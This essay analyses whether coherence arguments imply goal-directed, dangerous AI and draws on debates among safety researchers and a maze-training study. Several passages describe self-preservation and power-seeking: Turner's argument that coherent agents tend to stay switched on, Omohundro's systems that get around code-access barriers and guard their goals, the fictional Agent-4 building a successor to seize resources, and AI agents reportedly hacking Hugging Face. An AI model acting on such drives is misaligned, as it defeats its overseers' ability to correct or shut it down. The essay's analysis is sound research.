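Second, the definition excludes sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. We can't tell from any single snapshot of the world whether this happened, because the records may be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many moral rules also concern what people do along the way. An AI that never lies, even when a lie would lead to a better result, has preferences of this kind.

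The third objection is the most damaging, because it affects even agents that care only about states. Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with memories of San Jose, so their choices can't contradict each other. No axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about the passing of a second, or about the pattern of static on a television. When we call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting it a second later, we are ignoring the second that has passed.

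The prediction therefore also requires that the agent sort outcomes roughly as people do. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence as a guide to real behaviour and talk directly about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

### Goals as the simplest explanation

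The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that just finds blue things and fires a laser at them. We might credit it with a goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, but that goal doesn't explain why it also fires at blue holograms. We could add an exception for holograms to its utility function, and then others, but the essay calls this "overfitting a curve", because a curve with a bend for every point can fit any set of points without explaining them.

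*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019) builds on this idea by defining a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. A program to predict the twitching robot could just print "twitch" again and again. It could instead model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores highest on Shah's utility function, but it would then be much longer and predict no better. By contrast, we could work out a chess program's next move by following its code on paper, but it is usually far easier to ask which move would help it win.

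Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet these people needn't fear that laptops will take over. This is a good objection to the version of the definition in which "best" depends on who is predicting. It has less force against Fernandez's other version, which is based on the shortest program that predicts the system. The length of that program doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about laptops, and it varies only by a limited amount between programming languages.

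Another reader objected that, to find out whether a proposed AI would fit the definition, we would have to work out how it would behave and compare that with what various maximisers would do. Once we knew how it would behave, we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

The definition excludes the twitching robot, as Fernandez intended, but that doesn't show that capable systems will meet the definition. Fernandez expects that most systems more intelligent than people will, but leaves the argument for another occasion. Another reader tried to supply part of that argument, reasoning that real systems must have some simpler structure because a policy that responded arbitrarily to every possible history would need a table larger than the physical universe. That is true, but a simple structure need not include a goal. As Shah pointed out, a randomly twitching robot is easy to build.

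### Choices the agent never faced

One critic of Shah's essay argued that the condition of maximising expected utility rules out very little when we see only one sequence of actions, but much more when we know everything the agent would have done in other circumstances. For software, we can often learn this by running it many times. Shah accepted that the condition is not empty when an observer has this information.

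Shah's construction already covers what the agent would do after every possible history, so extra information helps only if the same outcome can appear in several choices with different odds. Suppose the traveller prefers the circular trip to a day at home. But when a coin flip will send them to the dentist on heads, they prefer the day at home to the trip if it lands tails. This violates independence, and no utility function over those three outcomes fits both preferences. A utility function could still fit both if it treated a trip after the coin lands tails as a different outcome from a trip without a coin flip. Knowing more of the agent's choices therefore constrains the utility function only if we also limit how finely it can distinguish outcomes.

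The critic's favourite example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that energy is limited and that the bacterium has no preferences about how it uses energy for its own sake, the theory makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. Shah agreed that for a particular system the right assumptions are often obvious. The essay criticised a more abstract argument, in which an AI's danger is deduced from its intelligence without examining any particular AI.

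### Agents that already have goals

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted Shah's mathematics but thought Shah was answering a claim that Yudkowsky had not made. Kosoy read the coherence arguments as assuming that an agent has goals and then showing that expected utility is the right way to model it. Omohundro's paper on AI drives fits this reading, because it defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. Yudkowsky's examples about pizza and fruit, in which only the food and the money matter, also fit.

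On Kosoy's reading, the argument applies only to agents with goals, so Shah's counterexample of a twitching robot doesn't refute it. But we can then no longer use the argument to infer that a capable machine will have goals. Kosoy also conceded that knowing such agents maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further restrictions on the utility function, and suggested that researchers look for theorems with better assumptions. Shah replied to Kosoy's interpretation that readers came away believing the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it.

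### Counting preference orderings

The researcher Alex Turner offered a way to predict a coherent agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to rank three states from best to worst. The "off" state comes first in two of them, so the agent stays on under the other four. If staying on gave it a choice of nine states, it would stay on under nine tenths of the possible rankings.

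Turner proved more general results of this type. We can turn any coherent preferences over lotteries into others by swapping the labels on the outcomes, as we might swap the names of the three states. In the situations the theorems cover, most of the resulting preferences favour keeping options open. Turner concluded that coherent preferences over states are some evidence that an agent will prefer to stay switched on.

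The result no longer holds when the preferences are over histories of actions and observations. Four of the robot's eight possible histories begin with a left twitch and four with a right twitch, so if we swap labels among the eight in every possible way, the top-ranked history begins with each twitch equally often. Since every action leads to the same number of possible histories, none keeps more options open. Turner therefore agrees with Shah that we can infer nothing about what an agent will do from the coherence of its preferences over such histories.

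Turner's results are the most informative of these replies, because they show how the prediction changes with the type of outcome. They are weaker as a forecast, because the share of rankings that favour staying on is a probability only if a real system is equally likely to have any of them, and people don't choose goals for their software at random. Turner acknowledged this gap but thought it mattered little, because the results still show a general pressure.

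An earlier paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares relies on a different assumption. They proved that an agent will use up the resources in a region it doesn't care about, even if people live there, provided the extra resources let it achieve strictly more utility elsewhere. The theorem doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because the robot already has the highest possible utility.

### What the preferences are about

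Shah's original essay disputed the claim that we can infer an agent's goal-directedness from its intelligence alone, but not the claim that people are especially likely to build goal-directed agents. In a review of the essay a year later, Shah wrote that arguments for AI risk may well be right but rest on intuitions, and that no theorem proves them. Shah had become more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed, and thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. Shah also said that the concession about what an agent would do in other circumstances might call for a new title, "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk", but would leave the essay much the same.

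Shah is right on that narrower point. Each reply that yields a prediction adds an assumption about what the agent cares about. Turner's count requires preferences over states, the bacterium must not value its use of energy for its own sake, and Kosoy's agents have goals from the start. Fernandez adds that the goal must be simple enough to help us predict the system. These assumptions aren't far-fetched, but they don't follow from the four axioms. A commenter on the forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests dropping the technical vocabulary and asking how much an AI cares about what happens in the future. An AI that cares only about the distant future has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but one that also cares about how it acts now may have stronger reasons not to.

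The assumption that an AI will care about results needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky has since argued that training would eliminate preferences for going round in circles, and Grace replies to Shah that coherence still constrains an agent's behaviour when considered together with the agent's internal preferences. Both arguments depend on how real systems acquire their preferences, which we can't learn from a utility function fitted to their behaviour.

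## Whether an inconsistent agent would revise itself

Grace argues that coherence pressure acts on whatever produces an agent's behaviour, even if an observer could fit a utility function to that behaviour. She imagines two cars parked in driveways, with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer could explain both parked cars by supposing that the people inside want to stay put. But the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off, while the first has no reason to move.

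### From conflict to stronger pursuit

For Grace, an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it really has. Even the twitching robot would be incoherent if its twitches came from urges that pulled against each other. Her argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour that some utility function fits may still come from conflicting preferences.
2. An agent with conflicting preferences wastes things it wants. If it can notice the waste and change itself, it has a reason to do so.
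3. The reformed agent will usually have much the same aims as before, with less conflict between them.
4. An agent that wastes less gets further with its aims, so it is more strongly goal-directed.

Assistant-Bot, the program that pays $2 a week extra for morning classes and then gives them up for a $1 discount, illustrates the first two steps. Some utility function fits its purchases, but the program weighs its wants inconsistently, so it habitually spends money for nothing in return. Because it wants its user to keep money, it has a reason to change these habits. If they come from its preferences, the natural change is to weigh its wants consistently.

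For the third step, Grace describes a creature that is indifferent between buying a red ball and not buying it at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it is also indifferent about selling at those prices, it might buy a red ball for 15 and sell it for 10, losing five blue balls. Grace expects such a creature to settle on a fixed rate, such as 12. She thinks it much less likely to start caring about buying red and blue balls in a particular order, or about riding a dolphin. A creature that values red balls at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days has no inconsistency to repair, because it sees a red ball on a Tuesday as a different good from a red ball on another day.

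The fourth step is that inconsistency wastes effort. Grace's example is a company that rotates three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its central business. The company would achieve more under any one of them. This step depends on the third, because a creature that became consistent by pursuing dolphins instead of balls, in a world with plenty of balls and no dolphins, might achieve less than before.

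Grace's argument implies that an agent will become more coherent by ceasing to work against itself, which it can do while still caring about many things. The creature with a fixed rate, for example, still wants balls of both colours. One reader of Grace's essay pointed out that animals generally pursue several goals at once and accept less than the maximum of each, and that obsession and addiction, which are very single-minded, have not become the norm.

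### How strong the pressure is

Of her three sources of coherence pressure, Grace works out only the agent's own incentive to reform, and expects the others to be similar. On the AI Impacts page she adds four conditions for an agent to reform without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the fault lies in how a large number of preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
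- The prospect of loss moves it towards coherence, and it does not conclude instead that losing money is good.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Each condition can fail on its own. For example, a program without access to its own settings fails the last condition even if it detects its own inconsistency.

Grace also points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure on them to be consistent can't have been overwhelming. She doesn't put much weight on this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution a very long time. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

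A commenter suggested that an agent might instead respond to a money pump by blocking that one pump. Assistant-Bot, for instance, could adopt a rule against accepting a discount within a month of an upgrade. This would prevent the loss but leave the inconsistent weights in place, and Assistant-Bot would then have less reason to fix them. An agent that loses something in a wider range of situations needs more of these rules, which makes a general reform more attractive by comparison.

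Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments on Grace's essay, she separated weakly having goals, which means having some sort of drive towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense as a route from the first to the second, but still objected to the earlier step from intelligence to goals, since an expert system might be very capable and have no goals. Grace pictured a scale of goal-directedness with a force pulling systems up it. The force is probably absent at the very bottom. Above that, it might be substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or it might be weak everywhere except close to the top. Shah agreed that nobody knows which. This matters because a force that is strong only near the top would hardly affect systems with weak and conflicting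 goals.

Ngo had a more basic complaint. He said he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser, and thought nobody else did either, though he didn't consider the claim false. He compared utility to the health points in a video game. People do die if they take too much damage, and somebody could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if a theory of health points helped doctors decide whom to treat first, it would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about that use, but said that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong, because the concept has no meaning at the level of cells and tissues.

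Ngo's complaint is strongest against the third step. Whether a reformed agent resembles its old self depends on what its preferences were, and Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know. In a note, she suggests that they might be comparisons between pairs of things, rules that link situations to actions, or feelings about options combined with a few prohibitions. The couple in the car can each explain what they want, but in a single program it may be much less clear what the conflicting parts are.

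### An agent that can trade its way anywhere

Even an agent with clear preferences poses a problem for the second step. In another note to her essay, Grace doubted whether an incoherent creature "should necessarily want to reform, by its own lights". She later returned to the question in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, using the example of an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy or sell apples at either price.

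| Trade | Apples | Money |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | $0 |
| Sells one apple for $2 | 1 | $2 |
| Buys two apples for $1 each | 3 | $0 |
| Sells two apples for $1 each | 1 | $2 |
| Buys one apple for $2 | 2 | $0 |

The agent gains an apple and then loses it again, without making a trade it minds. As long as it can borrow whatever it needs partway through, the same method can take it from any combination of apples and dollars to any other. To gain A apples and D dollars, it sells A + D apples at $2 and buys 2A + D apples at $1. The change in apples is (2A + D) − (A + D) = A, and the change in money is 2(A + D) − (2A + D) = D. To gain three apples and $10, for instance, it sells 13 apples and buys 16. The reverse trades take the apples and the money away again.

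The agent is indifferent at every step, so it seems to value all these combinations equally. The problem also affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples.

From its own point of view, an inconsistent agent has no obvious reason to reform. Losing a dollar for nothing looks bad if the agent compares how much it had before and after, but it was happy to make each of the trades that added up to that loss. Similarly, the pizza customer who pays a cent to end up with the same slice saw every swap as an improvement. Grace asks why the customer should reform because of the lost cent and ignore the improvements. By the same reasoning, the agent could justify making its preferences less coherent. She compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

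Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly inconsistent people don't regard everything as equally good, and they seem to her to become more coherent over time. She wanted an explanation of this tendency that would also apply to unfamiliar artificial minds.

The apple argument assumes that the agent accepts every conclusion it could reach by linking its comparisons together, but an agent with intransitive preferences may not. If offered a direct choice between two apples and three, it might take three every time. Its direct comparison would then conflict with its chain of trades, and its preferences don't determine which to give up. This is a smaller problem than total indifference, but inconsistent preferences alone still don't give an agent a reason to make them consistent.

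### What could give reform a direction

The leading reply to Grace's question starts from a choice between three prizes:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates that are just OK

Offered A or B, people may well take B, because they can keep the ugly plates as spares or use them for target practice. Offered B or C, they may take C, because its plates are nicer on average. Offered C or A, they will take A for the same reason. Nobody has run this exact experiment, which the reader adapted loosely from one in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. But the circle of preferences is believable, because each pair of prizes draws attention to a different feature.

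Suppose somebody holding A pays 25 cents for each switch, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. They end up with the same plates they started with and 75 cents less. We would expect them to notice this quickly, because they will compare their position now with their position three steps ago. Each switch offered either more plates or nicer ones, but the three together gained them nothing. To judge the three switches a mistake, they only need to prefer having more money, which is useful for almost any purpose.

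The reader also described a preference about preferences. People can dislike having two aims that conflict, because resolving the conflict lets them do better on both. Success reinforces the habit of looking for such conflicts, and resolving them makes people's aims more consistent, much as traders who look for price differences make a market's prices more consistent.

Both suggestions explain why a person, or a program built along similar lines, would move towards coherence by adding something to the original inconsistent preferences. The agent has to trust its comparison between the start and the end more than the chain of swaps between them, or it has to want its preferences not to conflict. An agent with neither would still be in the apple trader's position. The reader thought that designers would supply what was missing, since nobody wants to build an AI that considers all futures equally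 good, but that gives the designers, rather than the agent, a reason to act.

Another reader suggested that some inconsistencies stay confined to one area. People who regard something as sacred will often spend money on it but refuse to sell it at any price. If the apple trader were willing to buy apples but never to sell them, it couldn't complete a circle of trades. Its two prices would then do little harm beyond an occasional overpayment, so it would have little reason to revise itself.

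An agent could sensibly want to become slightly more coherent without wanting to become fully coherent. In one exchange in *Is strong coherence anti-natural?*, the first question is whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected-utility maximiser, and someone replies by asking instead whether you would take one that made you slightly more coherent, or slightly less. A population of people who would take the pill for slightly more coherence but refuse the first one would tend to become more coherent, but would stop well short of becoming expected-utility maximisers.

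### Several repairs for one fault

An agent that has decided to become coherent must still choose which coherent preferences to adopt. Suppose that the $1 discount is available only with the upgraded membership, and that Assistant-Bot's user would lose only the morning classes by going in the evenings. At least three coherent sets of preferences could replace Assistant-Bot's current ones.

| New preference | Upgrade for $2 | Discount of $1 | Result each week |
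|---|---|---|---|
| Classes are worth $3 | Accepts | Refuses | $7, with classes |
| Classes are worth 50 cents | Refuses | Never comes up | $5, without classes |
| Agreeing to offers is worth more than a few dollars | Accepts | Accepts | $6, with classes the user can't attend |

The first two repairs each reverse one of Assistant-Bot's two decisions, so its record gives no reason to favour one over the other. The third reverses neither, so it is the closest to the original if we judge resemblance by behaviour. But Assistant-Bot would still keep the useless membership and would merely stop counting it as a waste, just as the pizza customer could learn to enjoy swapping slices.

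Grace can answer that Assistant-Bot never cared about agreeing to offers, so the third repair would give it a new aim when it only needed to adjust its old ones. This seems right, but her third step is then about how closely motives resemble each other. To apply it to a real system, we would need a way to identify motives apart from behaviour, which Ngo says we lack.

Even repairs that keep the old motives can lead to very different behavior. Suppose two ball collectors start with the same preferences, but one settles on a rate of 11 blue balls for a red one and the other settles on 14. If the market price is 13, the first will sell all its red balls and the second will spend all its blue balls on red ones. Both have stopped wasting balls and act more decisively than before, as Grace's fourth step predicts, but they end up with opposite collections. So the argument, if it works, better predicts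 how firmly a reformed agent will act than what it will try to get.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to decide deliberately how to weigh its goals against each other. In his example, a program that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters when it can't play both, and it can record the answer in a utility function. He expected the system to study itself closely before changing its own software, because a change would affect everything it did afterward. He also expected it to write its goals down clearly, so that later versions would keep serving them as they made further changes.

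Omohundro didn't think programmers could prevent a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. He expected a system with a reason to improve itself to look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building another program to run the computations it couldn't run itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he described any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement and concluded that systems will work to become increasingly rational.

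Omohundro also argued that systems will protect their goals. A program that loves books would guard against any mutation, or any suggestion from an arsonist, that might make it want to burn them. He allowed for a few odd exceptions. For example, a system might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage space, or add a desire for revenge to deter attacks.

These two predictions fit together well for a system that has one utility function and only makes mistakes in pursuing it, but less well for a system whose preferences conflict. Suppose the program cares more about chess on some days and more about checkers on others. On a chess day it has reason to fix the weights permanently in favour of chess, because otherwise it will neglect chess later, and on a checkers day it has the same reason to favour checkers. Which game it ends up favouring may depend only on the day it learns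 to edit itself. A program that could foresee this might agree on a compromise with its future self, but several compromises would be better for both sides than continued conflict. Omohundro recognised that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, but his argument doesn't determine how the parts will settle their conflict.

### Which part would take over

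In a comment on Shah's original essay, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong conjectured that if part of an AI is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the behaviour that isn't, and the AI will then act as an expected-utility maximiser. He wondered whether somebody could prove how little goal-directedness is enough to start this process. Shah thought the conjecture seemed right, but was uneasy about dividing an AI into parts and noted that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI. Shah also considered defining goal-directed behaviour as the kind that tends to grow and outcompete other kinds. The conjecture would then be close to true by definition, but it would remain open whether the behaviour that wins looks anything like pursuing a goal.

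Another commenter objected that chess programs seem completely goal-directed and play better than any person, yet nobody had seen one shut down the other programs on a computer to get more memory. Someone described how this could happen. A program that learns from its own games might search so widely early in a game that the computer ran out of memory. The operating system would close other programs to free some, and the chess program could then search more deeply and win more often. It might learn to do this regularly without any information about the other programs. This didn't persuade the objector, because the story depends on details of memory management that no general theorem about goals would reveal. Armstrong's purge depends on similar details, since a goal-directed part can purge the others only if the system gives it some means of changing them.

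In a later version of the idea, Thane Ruthenis tried to explain in a forum discussion why the goal-directed part should win. He argued that a mind's long-term behaviour depends on whichever of its drives have long-term goals, since drives that respond only to the moment don't steer towards anything distant. In his view, the drives with long-term goals will try to control the short-sighted ones and will negotiate with each other about their plans. He concluded that any highly capable mind would modify itself to become coherent.

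Another participant gave an everyday example. During the day, he can see that it is stupid to browse Twitter in bed at midnight, but he knows he will do it if his phone is within reach, so he now leaves the phone outside his bedroom. Only his daytime drive leads him to plan around the other, an asymmetry that the apple trader lacked. But he has worked around the conflict without changing what he wants, and the urge to browse would presumably return with the phone.

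The same participant described two ferrets steering a person like a robot. One wants to argue on LessWrong and the other wants bagels. If they fight, the first will drop a box of 100 bagels to go and argue, and the second will sell the phone for $10 to buy three bagels. Both would do better if they agreed to maximise something like

min(c₁ × bagels, c₂ × time on LessWrong).

Under this agreement, the robot acts as a single agent with a utility function. However, the ferrets' wants don't determine c₁ and c₂. With a larger c₁, fewer bagels match a given amount of arguing, so every choice of the two numbers produces a coherent robot that divides its time differently.

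The user 1a3orn, whose post had started the discussion, replied that Ruthenis's conclusion follows only if far-sighted drives are the main influence on how a mind develops. In 1a3orn's view, data and environment generally shape a mind more than its present state does. A training process that rewards only short tasks would strengthen short-sighted drives. Several drives might together prevent another from dominating them. In a social setting, people may distrust anyone who pursues distant goals without firm rules for their behavior in the meantime. 1a3orn also doubted that it makes sense to attribute goals to individual drives.

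The original post gave another reason for doubt. People and language models both acquire a tangle of habits before they can reflect on them, and self-examination takes time and computation that could go into learning about the world. People become more capable by taking courses, earning money and befriending the powerful. Trying to find out what they really want involves different activities, such as going on long walks or trying unfamiliar things, and some people spend a lifetime on it and achieve little else. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* takes a similar view, treating values as context-dependent influences on decisions. It calls for demonstrations of systems becoming more coherent and for research into which environments select for coherence and how strongly.

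How far each side is right depends on what the drives can do. 1a3orn's reply is strongest for ordinary training, where the developers' algorithm changes the system and the drives can influence the result only through the behaviour that the algorithm rewards or penalises. Ruthenis's argument is stronger for a system that runs for a long time, remembers its plans and can alter itself or choose what it learns from. Both agreed that a process able to complete long and complicated tasks must be consistent while it works on them, but 1a3orn argued that a mind can take part in many such processes, each with a different aim, without becoming coherent itself.

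A system might also postpone resolving its inconsistencies. Another participant mentioned Agent-4, a fictional AI in the scenario *AI 2027*, which has many conflicting habits and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It designs a successor to gather resources and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can work out the details of its goals later. Any agent whose conflicting aims all need the same resources could use this strategy. Such an agent could become far more goal-directed in seeking money and power while its preferences about what to do with them stayed inconsistent.

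## Whether training and competition favour coherence

An agent that never examines its own preferences can still become more coherent if something else corrects it. Developers adjust a system until it scores well, customers drop products that waste their money, and firms that keep losing money go out of business. Grace named these outside influences but did not analyse them in detail. Training is the easiest one to examine, because developers have to write down the rule they use to score the system.

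### What a reward penalises

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a small maze. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each move that did not reach it earned a reward of −0.1, and an episode stopped after 200 moves. Suppose the object is four moves from the start, and a separate four-move loop begins and ends at the start.

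| Behaviour | Moves | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the object | 4 | 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Goes round the loop once, then to the object | 8 | 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Goes round the loop until time runs out | 200 | −200 × 0.1 = −20 |

Now suppose the agent chooses at random whenever it stands at the start, and enters the loop with probability q. On average it makes q/(1 − q) laps, each costing 0.4. If we ignore the time limit, its average reward is

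0.7 − 0.4 × q/(1 − q).

The average is 0.3 when q is 0.5 and 0.6 when q is 0.2. Reducing q always raises the average, so an algorithm that makes small changes and keeps the helpful ones will push q towards zero. The agent doesn't have to notice the mistake, want to fix it or have access to its own settings, so most of the conditions Grace set for unaided reform don't apply.

Training removes the circling only because it loses reward. If moves carried no penalty, an agent that made 20 laps before fetching the object would earn as much as one that went straight there. If each move before the last added 0.1 to the reward instead of subtracting 0.1, the best policy would be to make 49 laps and reach the object on the last move, for a total of 20.9. Training teaches the agent not to give up reward for nothing, which is coherence relative to the reward, not coherence in general.

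Training pressure also acts only on situations that come up in training. If the loop exists in one maze out of 10,000, a habit of making one lap lowers the average score per episode by 0.00004, and random variation elsewhere could easily hide that. If the loop exists in none of the training mazes, the agent's behaviour there has no effect on its score. We can infer the direction of the pressure from the scoring rule, but its strength depends on how often a situation arises and how much reward is at stake.

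### Theorems about selection

In 2021 Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems". These would show what kinds of agent a process such as training, evolution or a market tends to favour across a broad range of environments. A selection theorem would start from a standard of success imposed from outside, rather than from the agent's own preferences about results, as the complete class theorem does.

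A classic result about betting, which John Kelly published in 1956, has this form. Imagine gamblers who can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If a gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads each time, the logarithm of their wealth grows in the long run by an average of

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when f is 0.2, and gives growth of about 2% per bet. In a crowd of gamblers who each keep to a fixed fraction, those who stake 20% will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money. Someone who maximises expected money will stake everything on every bet, and has less than a 1% chance of surviving ten of them. Yet that gambler's preferences are perfectly coherent. Competition eliminates them because they have the wrong utility function for the contest, while a gambler who stakes 20% out of superstition does very well.

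Wentworth and Lorell gave a more abstract result in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In their setting, the agent's current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the state at some final time has value. The theorem identifies the policies that cannot be optimal unless every final state is equally valuable.

Their example is a policy of always staying in the same room, in a world where the agent could move from any room to any other. For this policy to be optimal, a red room must be at least as valuable as a blue one, since an agent that starts in red stays there, and blue must be at least as valuable as red, since an agent that starts in blue stays there too. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all rooms are equally valuable.

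In the general case, we can draw an arrow from state A to state B whenever the policy ends in A from a position where it could have reached B. For the policy to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B. If every state can be reached from every other by following arrows, all the values must be equal. If not, some group of states has no arrows entering it from outside. The policy is then optimal if we give those states a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0.

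The theorem does not establish that staying put is a mistake. Wentworth's earlier pizza committee, which kept whatever topping it already had, followed much the same policy, and an agent that liked staying put would lose nothing by it. The theorem excludes such agents by assuming that only the final state matters. Under the same assumption, going in circles is not a mistake either, however long it lasts, provided the agent finishes in the right state.

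A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* accepted the result but objected that it assumes an agent with values attached to outcomes. The commenter asked why we should expect developers to pick such an agent when they build a superintelligence.

### Whether training removes preferences over histories

In a 2026 comment under Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky argued that almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, and that natural selection does the same to organisms. His example was an agent with circular preferences over apples, bananas and cherries, from which a trader could take three cents through a cycle of trades. One possible objection is that the agent might have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain those trades. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning would "crush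 out" any such preference. He added that agents with arbitrary preferences of this kind would have been too inconsistent to hack the AI company Hugging Face, as AI agents did in an incident that Levine dates to July 2026.

One reader replied that the argument for danger needs two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second is the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. On this reading, Shah claimed only that the argument needs the first part. The reader thought that Yudkowsky's point about training was a perfectly good way to supply it. Developers do train systems on results, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the system got the right answer. But Yudkowsky's point is a prediction about developers, and the reader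 thought that his earlier writing had assumed it without argument.

Another reader called the title of Shah's essay false and said it had led many people astray, though the argument beneath it was locally valid. The reader pointed out that the essay itself treats systems that maximise reward as a separate case, and that developers now train AI to do roughly that. The two readers then disagreed about what "coherence arguments" means, though the choice of definition doesn't change what anyone should expect from an AI. One used the term for a broad family of arguments that includes claims about training, while the other reserved it for the claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers.

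They also disagreed, more substantially, about a thought experiment in which a class of teenagers trades on a pretend stock market. The teenagers don't care how much play money they end up with, but badly want share prices to hit funny numbers such as 69 and 666. They would pass up easy profits, although the standard theory says that traders will take them. The other reader answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who follow coherent procedures. On this view, competition in markets favours coherence even if no trader wants to be coherent.

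That answer assumes that somebody will take the other side of a bad trade and that traders who lose their money stay broke. A teenager with $900 who keeps paying $69 for shares worth $60 loses $9 each time and has nothing left after 100 purchases, but only if somebody is willing to sell at that price. If the teacher hands out fresh play money every morning, the teenager can keep trading this way all year. The traders who survive a real market have also become consistent about money in particular, because money is what keeps them in business. The first reader similarly argued that, for AI, the only question is whether the system cares almost exclusively about outcomes.

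Yudkowsky is right about preferences that lower the agent's reward during training. If reward depends on cents and the environment offers those fruit trades, training will remove the circular preference, as it removes the laps in the maze. But a preference over histories will survive training if it doesn't lower reward, and so would the laps. Developers can also reward such preferences on purpose, for example by training a system never to lie. In an earlier forum discussion, one participant expected agents that deal with many others to face strong pressure to openly adopt rules like this. The opposing view was that people build intelligent agents because they know what results they want but not how to get them, so most of the training signal has to come from results.

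The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also argues, in *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, that superintelligent AI will behave as if only consequences mattered unless somebody invents a technique to prevent it. One reader doubted that Yudkowsky would go that far, and thought he might accept that an AI could also care about its own conduct.

### Goals that training leaves behind

Brown and Young's maze experiment directly tests how agents behave in situations that were never scored during training. In the basic version, every training maze contained a single object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps, and 96 copies of these agents then trained on a second object. The researchers put all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had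 colours or shapes that no agent had met before. Since training never involved a choice between objects, it could not have penalised an agent for choosing crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses.

The choices were nonetheless fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

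If A's score is one point higher than the other object's, the agent chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. The paper describes these preferences as coherent, but it tests only a looser, probabilistic version of transitivity and does not test independence or continuity.

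This result complicates the case for coherence pressure, because the agents became fairly consistent even though nobody exploited or penalised their inconsistencies. This is probably because they respond to features such as colour and shape. If an agent's liking for a red cross is its liking for red plus its liking for crosses, it will rank every object consistently without any further training.

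Brown and Young's model of training makes this assumption. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the scores of its colour and shape equally until they add up to 4, at which point the agent reaches the object about 98% of the time.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond in total | Red cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
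| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 2, so the red cross is only 2 points short, and red and cross gain a point each. The agent now reliably fetches red crosses, which is all the second stage scored. But if it sees a red diamond next to a red cross, it will usually go for the diamond. The second stage had no diamonds, so this preference never lowered the agent's score.

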